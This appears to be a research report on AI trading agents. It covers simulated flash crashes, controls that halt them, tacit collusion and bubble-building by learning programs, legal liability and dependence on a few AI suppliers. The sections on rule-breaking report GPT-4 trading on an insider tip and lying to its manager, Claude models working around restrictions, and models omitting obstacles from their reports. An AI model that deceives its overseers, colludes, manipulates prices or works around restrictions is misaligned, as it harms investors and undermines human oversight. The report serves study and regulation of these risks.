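The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. In 2013, a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account erased $136 billion in minutes as automated systems traded on it. The others were a fake tweet about the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2022 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. The table shows how often each model sold.

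| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, with one name changed | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon report | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna nearly always held its shares after the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation. But it treated the press release as true every time.

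The researchers replaced "Barack Obama" in the Associated Press tweet with "the President". When the tweet kept the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. It seems to have remembered the event instead of judging the claim. This is a form of look-ahead contamination. It means a firm can't test an agent's caution with famous hoaxes, because an agent that passes may still sell on a new one.

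### 400 agents in a simulated market

To find out what such decisions could do to a price, Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in a single asset worth $100. The price changes every second:

Price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

The price impact of trading, λ, starts at $0.0004 a share and rises to as much as five times that when the price becomes volatile, to imitate the loss of liquidity in 2010. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each AI agent holds 300 shares and decides what to do every 240 seconds, with the same odds of selling as in the decision tests. The agents do not all decide at the same moment.

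The researchers tested three shocks. Without agents, the false SEC headline lowers the price by only 0.1%, an outside trader's automated sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers it by 2.6%, and a similar sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes lowers it by 9.2%. The researchers counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

After the headline, 100 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 2% of runs, 150 did so in 30%, and 200 in 92%. With 300 or more agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models they used. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average before recovering, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings. Someone who had sold the asset short before spreading the false story could have profited without hacking any agents.

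A rough calculation made for this report, not taken from the paper, helps explain these falls. The 400 agents own 120,000 shares, and the headline reaches 14 in 15 of them, so they sell about 112,000 shares over 240 seconds, or 467 a second. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100, so they can absorb the sales once the gap reaches about $5.80 (467 ÷ 80). The table applies the same calculation to the other shocks.

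| Sellers | Shares sold per second | Fall by the author's own calculation | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside trader, 120,000 shares | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| Outside trader, 220,000 shares | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| 200 agents after the headline | 233 | $2.92 | At least 5% in 92% of runs |
| 400 agents after the headline | 467 | $5.83 | 9.6% |

The calculation is almost exact for the outside trader's steady sales, but it gives only about 60% of the fall that 400 agents caused, probably because agents sell in blocks of 300 shares at uneven intervals. A cluster of these orders makes the price volatile, which raises price impact, so the next cluster pushes the price further down. One of the researchers' checks supports this explanation. When they stopped price impact from rising with volatility, none of the runs with 200 agents crashed.

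Agents also deepened falls that began without any false news. In the larger outside sale, the price fell 9.2% without agents, 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800 DeepSeek agents. Luna agents made no difference. The DeepSeek agents sold because the price was falling and their positions were losing money.

The DeepSeek result is fairly solid. The researchers had only nine answers from each model for each market situation, so they tested the results by repeatedly redrawing those answers at random, and 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to between 15.8% and 18.1%. The Gemini results were much less stable. Depending on the draw, 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a crash in anywhere from none to all of the runs.

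### Which controls stopped the crashes

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that the academic designs lack:

- An automatic freeze stops new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without consulting the LLM.
- Hard limits cap each agent's position and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%.
- A second-source rule prevents an agent from acting on a headline until another source confirms it.

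They also added the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large companies' shares when a price stays too far from its recent average. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | Smaller outside sale | Larger outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
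| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The freeze worked against all three shocks. With hard limits alone, 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold before any of them had lost money. The exchange pause never started in 300 runs with the headline, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes and the five-minute average that the pause relies on fell along with the price.

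The second-source rule does nothing when agents are reacting to prices. The rule worked perfectly against the headline only because the researchers assumed that no second source would repeat it. When the rule failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed. The four real hoaxes came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so an agent that checked only the source's name would probably have trusted all four.

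Stop-losses, a common safety measure, made things much worse. A stop-loss sells an agent's shares, whereas the hard limits stop the agent from trading. With a stop-loss at the same 3%, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own 3% threshold. Even with the automatic freeze on, every run with the larger outside sale collapsed, because stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze.

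Halting an agent could leave its owner stuck with a falling share. Most of these runs favor waiting, because the asset is still worth $100 and its price recovers. But the researchers also tested a case in which the bad news was true and the asset lost 8% of its value. Without controls, agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than people who had held on.

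A fund that has borrowed may not be able to wait, because its lender can force it to sell. The simulated agents have no debts, so the experiment leaves out margin calls. The stop-loss runs are its closest approximation to them.

The freeze also halted trading when there was no shock, on average 0.6 times an hour in a market of 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour in a market of 400 Gemini agents. A looser setting caused fewer false alarms and still kept the falls within 1.5 percentage points of their size without agents.

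### Would real firms behave like this?

The experiment resembles the market for a thinly traded share in which many small investors use similar agents. The 400 agents own about $12 million of the share in total. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough for the headline to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents that the retail broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. But those agents would all have to own the same share and use the same model to make decisions.

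Professional funds usually sell more slowly. Suppose three funds each sell 40,000 Harrow shares, 2,000 at a time every fifteen minutes. Together they sell 120,000 shares, as many as the 400 agents own, but they take five hours, selling about 7 shares a second. By the same rough calculation, this would lower the price in the simulated market by about 8 cents. The researchers found a similar effect on a smaller scale. When agents split each sale into four orders, 200 of them no longer caused a crash, although 400 still did.

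But a fund facing a margin call may not have five hours. Leverage could therefore make professional funds more dangerous than the simulated agents, even though the funds trade more carefully on ordinary days.

Professional desks also have controls that the prototypes lack, such as the order limits the FMSB described, which operate outside the AI. US and EU rules require such controls for conventional algorithmic trading. Nobody outside the firms can tell whether those limits would act as quickly as the simulated freeze.

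Slower decisions may dampen the feedback. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the larger fall reached 17.3% when they decided every 240 seconds but 35.9% when they decided every 60, because the faster agents sold again before buyers had caught up. Differences in timing also helped. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%, but still did so in 97% of runs with 600. Firms could lose some of this protection if they adopt faster models to get ahead of rivals.

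Mixing models helped less. With equal numbers of Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini agents, 400 agents deepened the larger fall to 12.8%, and the headline still caused a crash in every run. The three models reacted differently to falling prices but mostly reacted the same way to bad news. All three are small, and the researchers did not test the strongest models of late 2026. Luna sometimes treated an unsourced headline as unreliable, and a stronger model might do so more often. But if stronger models also agree with each other more, as Ross and colleagues found, more of them may sell together when they are fooled.

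Agents can also push down a share's price without selling the share. In July 2026 Robinhood announced that all its US customers could let agents trade options. A put option gains value when the share price falls. Dealers who sell puts usually protect themselves by selling some of the shares, and they must sell more as the price drops. If many agents bought puts after a bad headline, the dealers' sales could deepen the fall. Wang and Saxena inferred this risk from how dealers hedge but did not simulate it.

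Officials have continued to warn that such feedback could occur. In June, Breeden warned about agents that act alike and said the danger would be greater if their objectives drifted, according to a news report carried by Euronext. In November, Hall warned that autonomous agents could also threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

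### Crashes that people have blamed on AI

Several websites say that AI traders have already caused a crash. Their evidence is poor.

No regulator or major news outlet seems to have reported the crash described in CallSphere's *AI Agents Cause First Major Financial Trading Incident*, a company blog post. The post says that a group of trading agents made the S&P 500 drop 2.3% in 47 seconds on March 11, 2026, and puts the loss at about $500 million, in a cluster of medium-sized technology companies. But a 2.3% fall in the S&P 500 would erase more than $1 trillion, and it would appear in public price records and on every financial news site.

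*The February Wick* (2026), a post on the blog of the cryptocurrency company BlockEden.xyz, says that 15,000 AI agents following the same strategy wiped out $400 million of liquidity in three seconds in February 2026. This claim also appears to have no independent confirmation. It is harder to rule out than a fall in the S&P 500, because cryptocurrency trades made outside the main exchanges can more easily go unnoticed, but a company blog post is not enough to establish it.

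The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025 was a more serious case. Exchanges liquidated, or forcibly closed, about $19 billion of traders' leveraged positions. AMBCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, says AI bots caused the crash by misreading market signals. It argues that agents programmed with the same rules of self-preservation create "a collective monster", but this is opinion, not trading data. Exchanges liquidate a position automatically when its collateral runs low, whether a person or a bot opened it, so the $19 billion shows how much leverage traders were using but not how many of them were AI agents.

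To show that AI traders caused a crash, investigators would need records of the time and account for each trade, as they had in 2010. They would also need to know which accounts LLMs controlled and what input each LLM had received just before it sold.

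## Collusion, rule-breaking and concealment by trading systems

The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes broke no rules when they sold in response to bad news or a falling price. But a system told to make money may also find ways to do so that its owner or the law forbids. This is a kind of misalignment, which means that a system pursues something other than what its users intend or the rules that bind them allow.

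In trading, misalignment could take three forms:

- Tacit collusion: competitors hold back from competing without any agreement or communication.
- Manipulation: a trader moves a price in order to profit from how others react.
- Rule-breaking and concealment: a system breaks a plain rule, such as the ban on trading on inside information, and hides it from its owner.

The evidence for collusion and manipulation comes from simulations of fairly simple learning software, while that for concealment comes mostly from tests of language models.

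### Why two funds might hold back

Suppose two funds both know that a Harrow share, priced at $50, is worth $56. Every 10,000 shares they buy together raise the price by $1, and each fund pays the final price for all its shares, so each fund's purchases make the other's more expensive.

| What the funds do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 20,000 | $54.00 | $40,000 |
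| Act as a cartel | 15,000 | $53.00 | $45,000 |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 15,000 and 22,500 | $53.75 | $33,750 and $50,625 |

A fund that cheats on the cartel earns $5,625 more in that round than it would have by cooperating. If the other fund then competes fully for two rounds, the cheater earns $5,000 less in each. The $10,000 loss exceeds the gain, so the threat of punishment can keep both funds at 15,000 shares.

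People have done something similar in real markets. In 1994 the economists Christie and Schultz found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading software could learn by itself to trade less aggressively. Their simulated market has two speculators that know what an asset is worth, noise traders, and a market maker that sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders. The market also includes investors who ignore news and buy when the price looks low by long-run standards. Each round brings a new asset, whose true value becomes public at the end of the round.

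The speculators use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation. The situation consists of the last round's price, the last round's true value and the current true value. With 31 price levels, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 scores. After each trade, the software updates one of them:

New score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score available next round)

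In the main runs, α was 0.01 and ρ, the weight on the future, was 0.95. If the old score is 1,000, the trade earns 60 and the best score available next round is also 1,000, the new score is 1,000.1. The software usually picks the order size with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random to learn more, and does this less often over time.

The two programs cannot communicate or see each other's orders. Nothing in their code mentions a rival.

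### Learning to punish

When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored the news, both programs learned to trade cautiously and to punish a rival that did not.

At first the programs place orders at random, and large orders score well. Both programs then keep placing large orders, which moves the price close to the true value, so profits shrink and the scores for large orders fall. Occasional experiments show that small orders do better after a moderate price move. Once both programs place small orders, the next price move is also moderate, so they tend to continue placing small orders. After a large price move, large orders still have the best score, so both programs switch to them. This switch works as a punishment, although neither program has any concept of cheating.

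Dou and colleagues checked this by disturbing the market after the programs had settled. When they forced one program to trade more heavily for a single round, it earned more and its rival lost money. In the next round both traded heavily, and both did worse than usual.

They also moved the price by adding noise orders. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar burst of heavy trading, which suggests that the programs react once the disturbance passes a threshold. Both programs had been holding back in these runs, so the burst punished them even though neither had cheated.

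The most convincing test removed the last price from the programs' inputs. Without it, the programs could no longer learn the punishment strategy, and their extra profit disappeared.

### Learning to be timid

When random trading mostly determines the price, a program cannot detect whether its rival has stopped colluding. Profits still stayed above the competitive level because both programs had wrongly learned to avoid strategies that had done badly by chance.

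Suppose a program places a large order for Harrow just as noise traders are also buying. The price overshoots and the program loses heavily. It then gives large orders a low score and stops placing them, so the score is never corrected, even though large orders are a good choice on average. If the noise traders had been selling, the program would have made a large profit and given large orders too high a score, but it would have kept placing them until ordinary results brought the score down.

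Small orders suffer less from this because noise affects their profits less. Both programs therefore end up too cautious, and each benefits from the other's caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and they call the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence". When they forced one program to trade heavily in the noisy market, it made more money, and its rival did not react.

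Economists disagree about whether to call this collusion. It may not qualify under the definition in an influential 2020 study of price-setting software by Calvano and colleagues, because no threat of retaliation sustains it. Dou and colleagues count it as collusion because the traders earn more than they would if they competed, and each could gain for one round by trading more aggressively.

The table shows which route the programs took in each kind of market.

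| Investors who ignore news | Quiet noise traders | Active noise traders |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Punishment | Learned caution |
| Few | Learned caution | Learned caution |

Speculators can punish a rival only if they can infer from the price what it did. When few investors trade without regard to news, the market maker pays more attention to what orders reveal about an asset's value, so the speculators must place smaller orders to avoid revealing what they know. Those orders are then hard to detect from the price.

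### How much the collusion costs

In the quiet market, the two programs earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, which was roughly 75% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. A 10% gain can be that large a share because even a perfect cartel of two adds little to profits. In the Harrow example, it raises them by only 12.5%, from $40,000 to $45,000.

Collusion can increase pricing errors by a larger percentage than it increases profits. If the two funds got 75% of the way to the cartel's profit, and each order still moved the price by the same amount, each fund would buy 17,500 Harrow shares and earn $43,750. The price would stop at $53.50 instead of $54, so anyone selling Harrow that day would receive 50 cents less a share. The gap between price and value would grow by 25%, from $2 to $2.50, while profits would rise by about 9%.

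In the simulations, stronger collusion also came with larger pricing errors, less informative prices and lower liquidity, however the programs had come to collude. In the quiet market, the losses fell almost entirely on the investors who ignored news. In the noisy market, those investors bore about 81% of the losses and the noise traders bore the rest.

Collusion is most likely when there are few traders. In larger groups, the simulated programs captured a smaller share of the extra profit available from colluding, even though each trader had more to gain from holding back. By the model's formulas, a perfect cartel of nine would earn about 2.8 times what nine competitors would. The risk is therefore higher in a small part of the market where two or three firms have the same information than in the market for a large company's shares.

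### Would real trading software do this?

More advanced software might collude more than programs that use Q-learning with a table, which is far simpler than modern AI. When Dou and colleagues let their programs remember more past prices and orders, collusion through punishment became stronger. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* found that deep-learning programs that set product prices can also learn to cut them after a rival does. That evidence comes from simulated shops, where a program can see a rival's price directly, whereas a trading program has to infer its rival's orders from a noisy market price.

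Training time is a bigger problem. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take between 3.4 and about 8,500 years. At a thousand rounds per second, it would take between six hours and eight and a half years, but the true value of a share does not become public every millisecond. The early rounds would also be too expensive for a fund to run with real money, because with the main settings the programs still chose their orders at random about 61% of the time after 10 million rounds.

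Newer methods need less time. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites 2026 work by Frick in which a newer learning method reached above-competitive prices much faster than standard Q-learning. Funds can also train software in a simulated market before it trades, and Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. However, if two funds train their programs separately, the programs never trade against each other during training. They might learn different thresholds, and each could then treat the other's normal orders as cheating.

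The simulated programs also faced the same opponent, using the same learning method, in a market whose rules never changed. Real funds replace models, hire new teams and close, so a punishment strategy that took millions of rounds to learn might stop working when one fund updates its model.

Learned caution doesn't require the programs to recognise each other. But the program that traded heavily in the noisy market made more money and suffered no retaliation, and a rival that tested large orders properly would discover this and could keep the profit. Learned caution can therefore last only if every important trader makes the same mistake. They might, because traders that use similar data or the same underlying model may share their errors (*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026).

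In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) is more confident that the results apply to real markets. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory, whereas AI agents do not know the difference. That is true of an agent that consists of a table of 46,500 numbers, but it may be wrong about language models. At the same conference, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, according to now.com Finance. Goldstein's argument also does not address whether the simulated market resembles a real one, which is where most of the doubt lies.

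Researchers cannot yet settle the matter with market data because, as Goldstein notes, they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, but that shows only that the technology is in use.

### Building a bubble to sell into

Q-learning programs of this kind react to what has worked before. The newer *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) studies speculators that also plan. Their software includes a module that estimates how today's orders will change tomorrow's market, so the software can accept a loss now for a larger profit later.

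The simulated market includes feedback traders, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited means. Suppose good news raises the true value of a Harrow share from $50 to $52. Two planning funds keep buying together until the price reaches $54. Feedback traders see it rising and push it to $57. The two funds sell to them on the way up and on the way down, and the price ends at $52, so the feedback traders have paid up to $57 for shares worth $52.

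Dou gives two reasons why this is harder to coordinate than holding back. First, once Harrow reaches $57, each fund would rather sell before the other, so a plan that suited both at $50 no longer suits either. Second, if one fund fails to buy at the start, no large bubble forms, and its partner has little means of punishing it.

The programs overcame both problems without communicating. They learned a more elaborate set of price triggers and, when feedback trading was strong, settled on building and exploiting bubbles. The strategy also works in reverse, by driving a price too low and buying from those who sell in response. According to Goldstein, the programs that only reacted to past results did not behave this way.

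The danger therefore depends heavily on who else is trading. If arbitrageurs had enough money, they would sell Harrow short at $54 and stop the bubble before it grew. Feedback traders certainly exist, since buying recent winners is one of the most common strategies in the share market. Some AI agents may also trade this way. Wang and Saxena's DeepSeek agents often sold because a price had fallen, which is the behaviour a speculator that plans ahead would need from the traders it exploits.

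Tacit collusion makes a price too slow to reflect news, while manipulation of this kind would create a bubble, in which the price overshoots and then falls. If the feedback traders have borrowed, the fall could also force them to sell.

### The agent that hid its tip

Language models can break a rule without millions of rounds of training because they already encode information about insider trading and how people cover it up.

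The best-known demonstration comes from *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, a 2023 paper by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception. They had an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a portfolio for an invented company. The agent's manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a much better quarter. The agent searched for good trades without success, and a colleague predicted a downturn. Another trader then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The agent had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

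GPT-4 bought the shares in about three-quarters of the runs. In private reasoning that the manager would not see, it often acknowledged that the tip was inside information. When it reported the trade to the manager, it hid the real reason about 90% of the time, typically by crediting market conditions. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually continued to lie.

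Nobody had instructed or trained the model to deceive. The researchers tried many variations, and misconduct became rarer when they reduced the pressure or made the ban clearer. But they designed the scenario to elicit misconduct, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would behave this way at an ordinary firm. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The experiment is best read as proof that such conduct was possible in 2023.

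Current evidence comes from broader tests and shows subtler problems. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

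OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than their predecessor. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's programming agent greatly reduced these omissions.

Both failures have equivalents in an investment firm, although neither company was testing trading systems. An agent refused access to a restricted data source might find a copy elsewhere. An agent that cannot open Harrow's latest accounts might base its forecast on last year's and not say so. The manager who approves its trade would then be misinformed, even though the agent said nothing false.

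Apollo's researchers caught GPT-4 because they could read its private reasoning and knew about the tip. A manager with only the agent's report would have seen a plausible, profitable trade.

### Hall's argument

Jonathan Hall combined these concerns in his 2024 speech, using an imaginary trading system called Flo. Flo trades by predicting what other traders will do, and its only goal is profit.

Hall argued that systems like Flo would tend to cooperate with each other. When the same traders meet repeatedly, the most profitable strategy is often to cooperate until somebody gives a reason to stop. His evidence for trading was an earlier version of Dou, Goldstein and Ji's paper, so his warning about collusion does not independently support their result. He added that AI agents may develop ways of communicating that people cannot interpret, and may alter each other's goals as they learn.

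Hall's second step goes further than either simulation. Flo predicts other people's forced trades, so a sudden market move is an opportunity for it. It might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and deliberately make a shock worse. On calm days it would look harmless because it would have nothing to amplify. An ordinary trial period would be a poor test, so Hall wanted stress tests that search for hidden goals.

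Hall saw some hope in training. In 2022 Anthropic had described a way to train a model to follow a written set of principles, called a constitution, and he suggested that Flo's constitution could include the regulator's rule book. Firms would have to keep reinforcing the rules, since a system that continues to learn can forget earlier lessons. They would also have to test whether the system valued compliance "rather than just not getting caught". The 2023 experiment shows why such tests matter, because a model that knows the rules well is also better placed to hide a breach.

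Hall has distinguished the warning from current market conditions. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* said that financial firms did not yet seem to have adopted more advanced forms of AI. By November, Hall was again warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, Jakubowski reports.

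### Who broke the law?

Suppose two funds' systems learn to hold back when buying Harrow. The traders asked only for profit, and the programmers wrote only a learning method. The argument that nobody has broken the law rests on three premises:

1. Collusion law requires an agreement, and manipulation law usually requires intent.
2. Only people can agree to something or intend it.
3. No person chose this conduct.

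The law on collusion does largely depend on intent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, covers agreements, and Dou and colleagues say that enforcers look for communication or other evidence of shared intent. For manipulation, the role of intent varies by country. The US Securities Exchange Act bans a series of trades that moves a share's price if the purpose is to draw in other buyers or sellers. British and EU market abuse rules can treat trades that give false or misleading signals as manipulation without proof of intent. A planning system that built a bubble in Harrow might therefore be easier to act against in London than in New York.

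Goldstein explains that the law looks for communication because regulators have assumed that people find it hard to keep up a cartel without talking. On that assumption, a lack of contact was good evidence that there was no cartel. If software can sustain a cartel without communicating, that inference fails and the rule may have to change.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, draws the opposite conclusion. He accepts that there was no agreement or intent, and asks how there can be collusion or wrongdoing without them. This is a strong point about words and current law, but it does less to answer the economic complaint, since the person who sold Harrow at $53.50 instead of $54 lost the same 50 cents whatever the conduct is called.

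Brown's side has a better argument on remedies. Every large fund already buys slowly to avoid driving up the price it pays. A law could forbid two funds from agreeing to buy 17,500 shares each, but it could hardly order each to buy 20,000. A regulator would need to distinguish a fund that holds back to limit its own costs from one that does so to limit its rival's.

The second premise has caused little trouble so far, because courts have been able to find a person responsible for what the program did. In 2015 a US jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others while intending to cancel them. His software placed the orders, but the programmer testified about what Coscia had asked him to build. If a system learned to spoof on its own, its programmer might truthfully testify that nobody had asked for that.

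The third premise is weaker than it looks. People chose the system's goal, its data and the market in which it trained, and they chose to keep it running. In the simulation, collusion through punishment vanished when the programs had no access to the last price, so it depended on one design decision. But hardly any trading system could work without recent prices, and including them is no evidence of bad faith. The staff's response after the misconduct began is better evidence of whether the firm acted in good faith. A firm may be honestly surprised the first time its system pumps up a share price. But if a test report described the pattern in March and the system was still doing it in June, the firm can no longer say that nobody chose it.

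Hall would hold the manager responsible in any case. He argued that a manager who deploys a complex system has chosen it over a simpler one and must answer for any harm the simpler one would not have caused. This approach works well when the conduct itself is illegal but badly for tacit collusion, because a manager whose system colludes without an agreement has not broken a law that forbids only agreements.

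The table sets out what an investigator could hope to prove in each case.

| Conduct | What a case usually needs | Useful evidence | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit collusion | An agreement between firms | Messages; joint training of the systems | Without either, trading cautiously is generally lawful |
| Manipulation | In the US, usually intent | The system's goal, test reports, and what staff did after a warning | A first episode that nobody foresaw |
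| Insider trading | A trade made with inside information | A log showing that the agent read the tip before it placed the order | Whether the firm "knew" what only its agent had read |

The agent that misled its manager would therefore be the easiest of the three to investigate, provided the firm had kept everything the agent read and wrote. Two programs that each buy slightly less than they could, without communicating, would leave only ordinary orders in their logs.

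## Dependence on a few AI suppliers

Suppose one fund buys a company's shares because its order backlog is growing, and another sells them short because it expects a recession. A test for crowding would find nothing in common between the two funds. But if both use the same rented model to read company filings, an outage would leave them both without it at the same time.

The dependence usually has two layers. The fund rents a model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the model runs in the data centres of a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Four things can then go wrong:

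- Outage: the service stops for minutes or days.
- Withdrawal: the developer or a government takes the model away.
- Unannounced change: the model still answers, but differently.
- Leak: research that the fund sent to its supplier reaches somebody else.

### How few suppliers there are

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, surveyed 196 financial firms and published the results on October 26, 2026. The table compares them with those from the 2024 survey, using figures from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

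| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers' share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Outside suppliers' share of the systems that firms rate most important | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest providers' share of cloud relationships | 73% | 79% |

Different firms answered in each year, so the small changes mean little, but the rise from 35% to 53% in the third-party share of highly important systems is harder to dismiss. However, firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*), so fewer than 4 in every 100 systems are both highly important and supplied from outside. In 2024 the figure was between 5 and 6, and it has fallen because firms have since added many minor systems.

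Firms also know less about their suppliers' AI than about systems they build. Wraight reports that 24% of firms claimed deep knowledge of their suppliers' AI, compared with 77% for systems they had built, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that OpenAI was the most widely used model developer among the financial firms it surveyed worldwide. OpenAI served 76% of firms, compared with 57% for Google and 35% for Anthropic, so at least 33% used both OpenAI and Google. Anthropic says that the ten largest US banks on the Fortune 500 list now use Claude, and PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) names a hedge fund firm among Anthropic's other customers. Large banks lend to hedge funds, so a failure at one supplier could affect a fund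 and its lender on the same day.

These figures cover banks and insurers as well as investment firms. They show that finance has few suppliers, but do not measure how many hedge funds would have to stop trading if one of those suppliers became unavailable.

### Outages

A major cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

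Renting a second model protects a fund much less if both models run on the same cloud. If each model failed independently 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, both would be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. If the cloud they share also failed 0.1% of the time, both would be down for about nine hours a year, roughly 40 times as long.

For now, losing a language model would mostly interrupt research. The UK survey asked 105 firms detailed questions about agents, and DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expected to use them within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments. A cloud failure is worse because it can also cut off a fund's access to its data and ordinary trading software.

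An AI supplier's outage on a quiet afternoon delays a fund's work by a few hours. During a sharp fall in prices, managers who rely on the supplier's tool to read the news might cut positions they can no longer check, and managers at other funds might do so at the same time.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. New York time on Friday, June 12, it received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

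The order stemmed from a cybersecurity concern. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same weaknesses. The cause had nothing to do with finance, so a fund could not have predicted the order from its own use of the model.

US share trading had closed 81 minutes earlier, so funds had about 64 hours to find a replacement before Monday's opening. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after eleven full US trading days. Customers who rented the model through a cloud provider got it back soon afterwards.

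What would a fund have had to replace? The table supposes that it had used the withdrawn model throughout its research.

| Use of the model | After the withdrawal | What the fund must replace |
|---|---|---|
| Writing signals that run as fixed rules | Existing signals keep trading | Nothing at once; later, help with repairing the code |
| Scoring news for a signal | The scores stop | The model, and the thresholds chosen for it |
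| Running research projects | Unfinished projects stop | The model, its instructions and the tests of its work |
| Checking proposed trades | Trades wait, or go ahead unchecked | The check, before the market opens |

The thresholds are easy to overlook. Suppose the fund buys shares in any company whose news scores above 0.7, and the old model scored 40 of 400 companies that high. The new model gives slightly higher scores, so 70 companies pass. On Monday the fund would buy $2 million of shares in each of 30 more companies, $60 million in total, although nothing had happened to any of them. To prevent this, the fund would have to choose a new threshold by running the new model on old news, which carries the usual risk of look-ahead contamination.

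Other funds would probably switch to the same replacement. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's most obvious alternative, stayed available throughout. If fifty funds had moved their scoring to it over one weekend, their scores could all have shifted in the same direction. Withdrawing one model might then have caused the correlated trading that people fear from its use.

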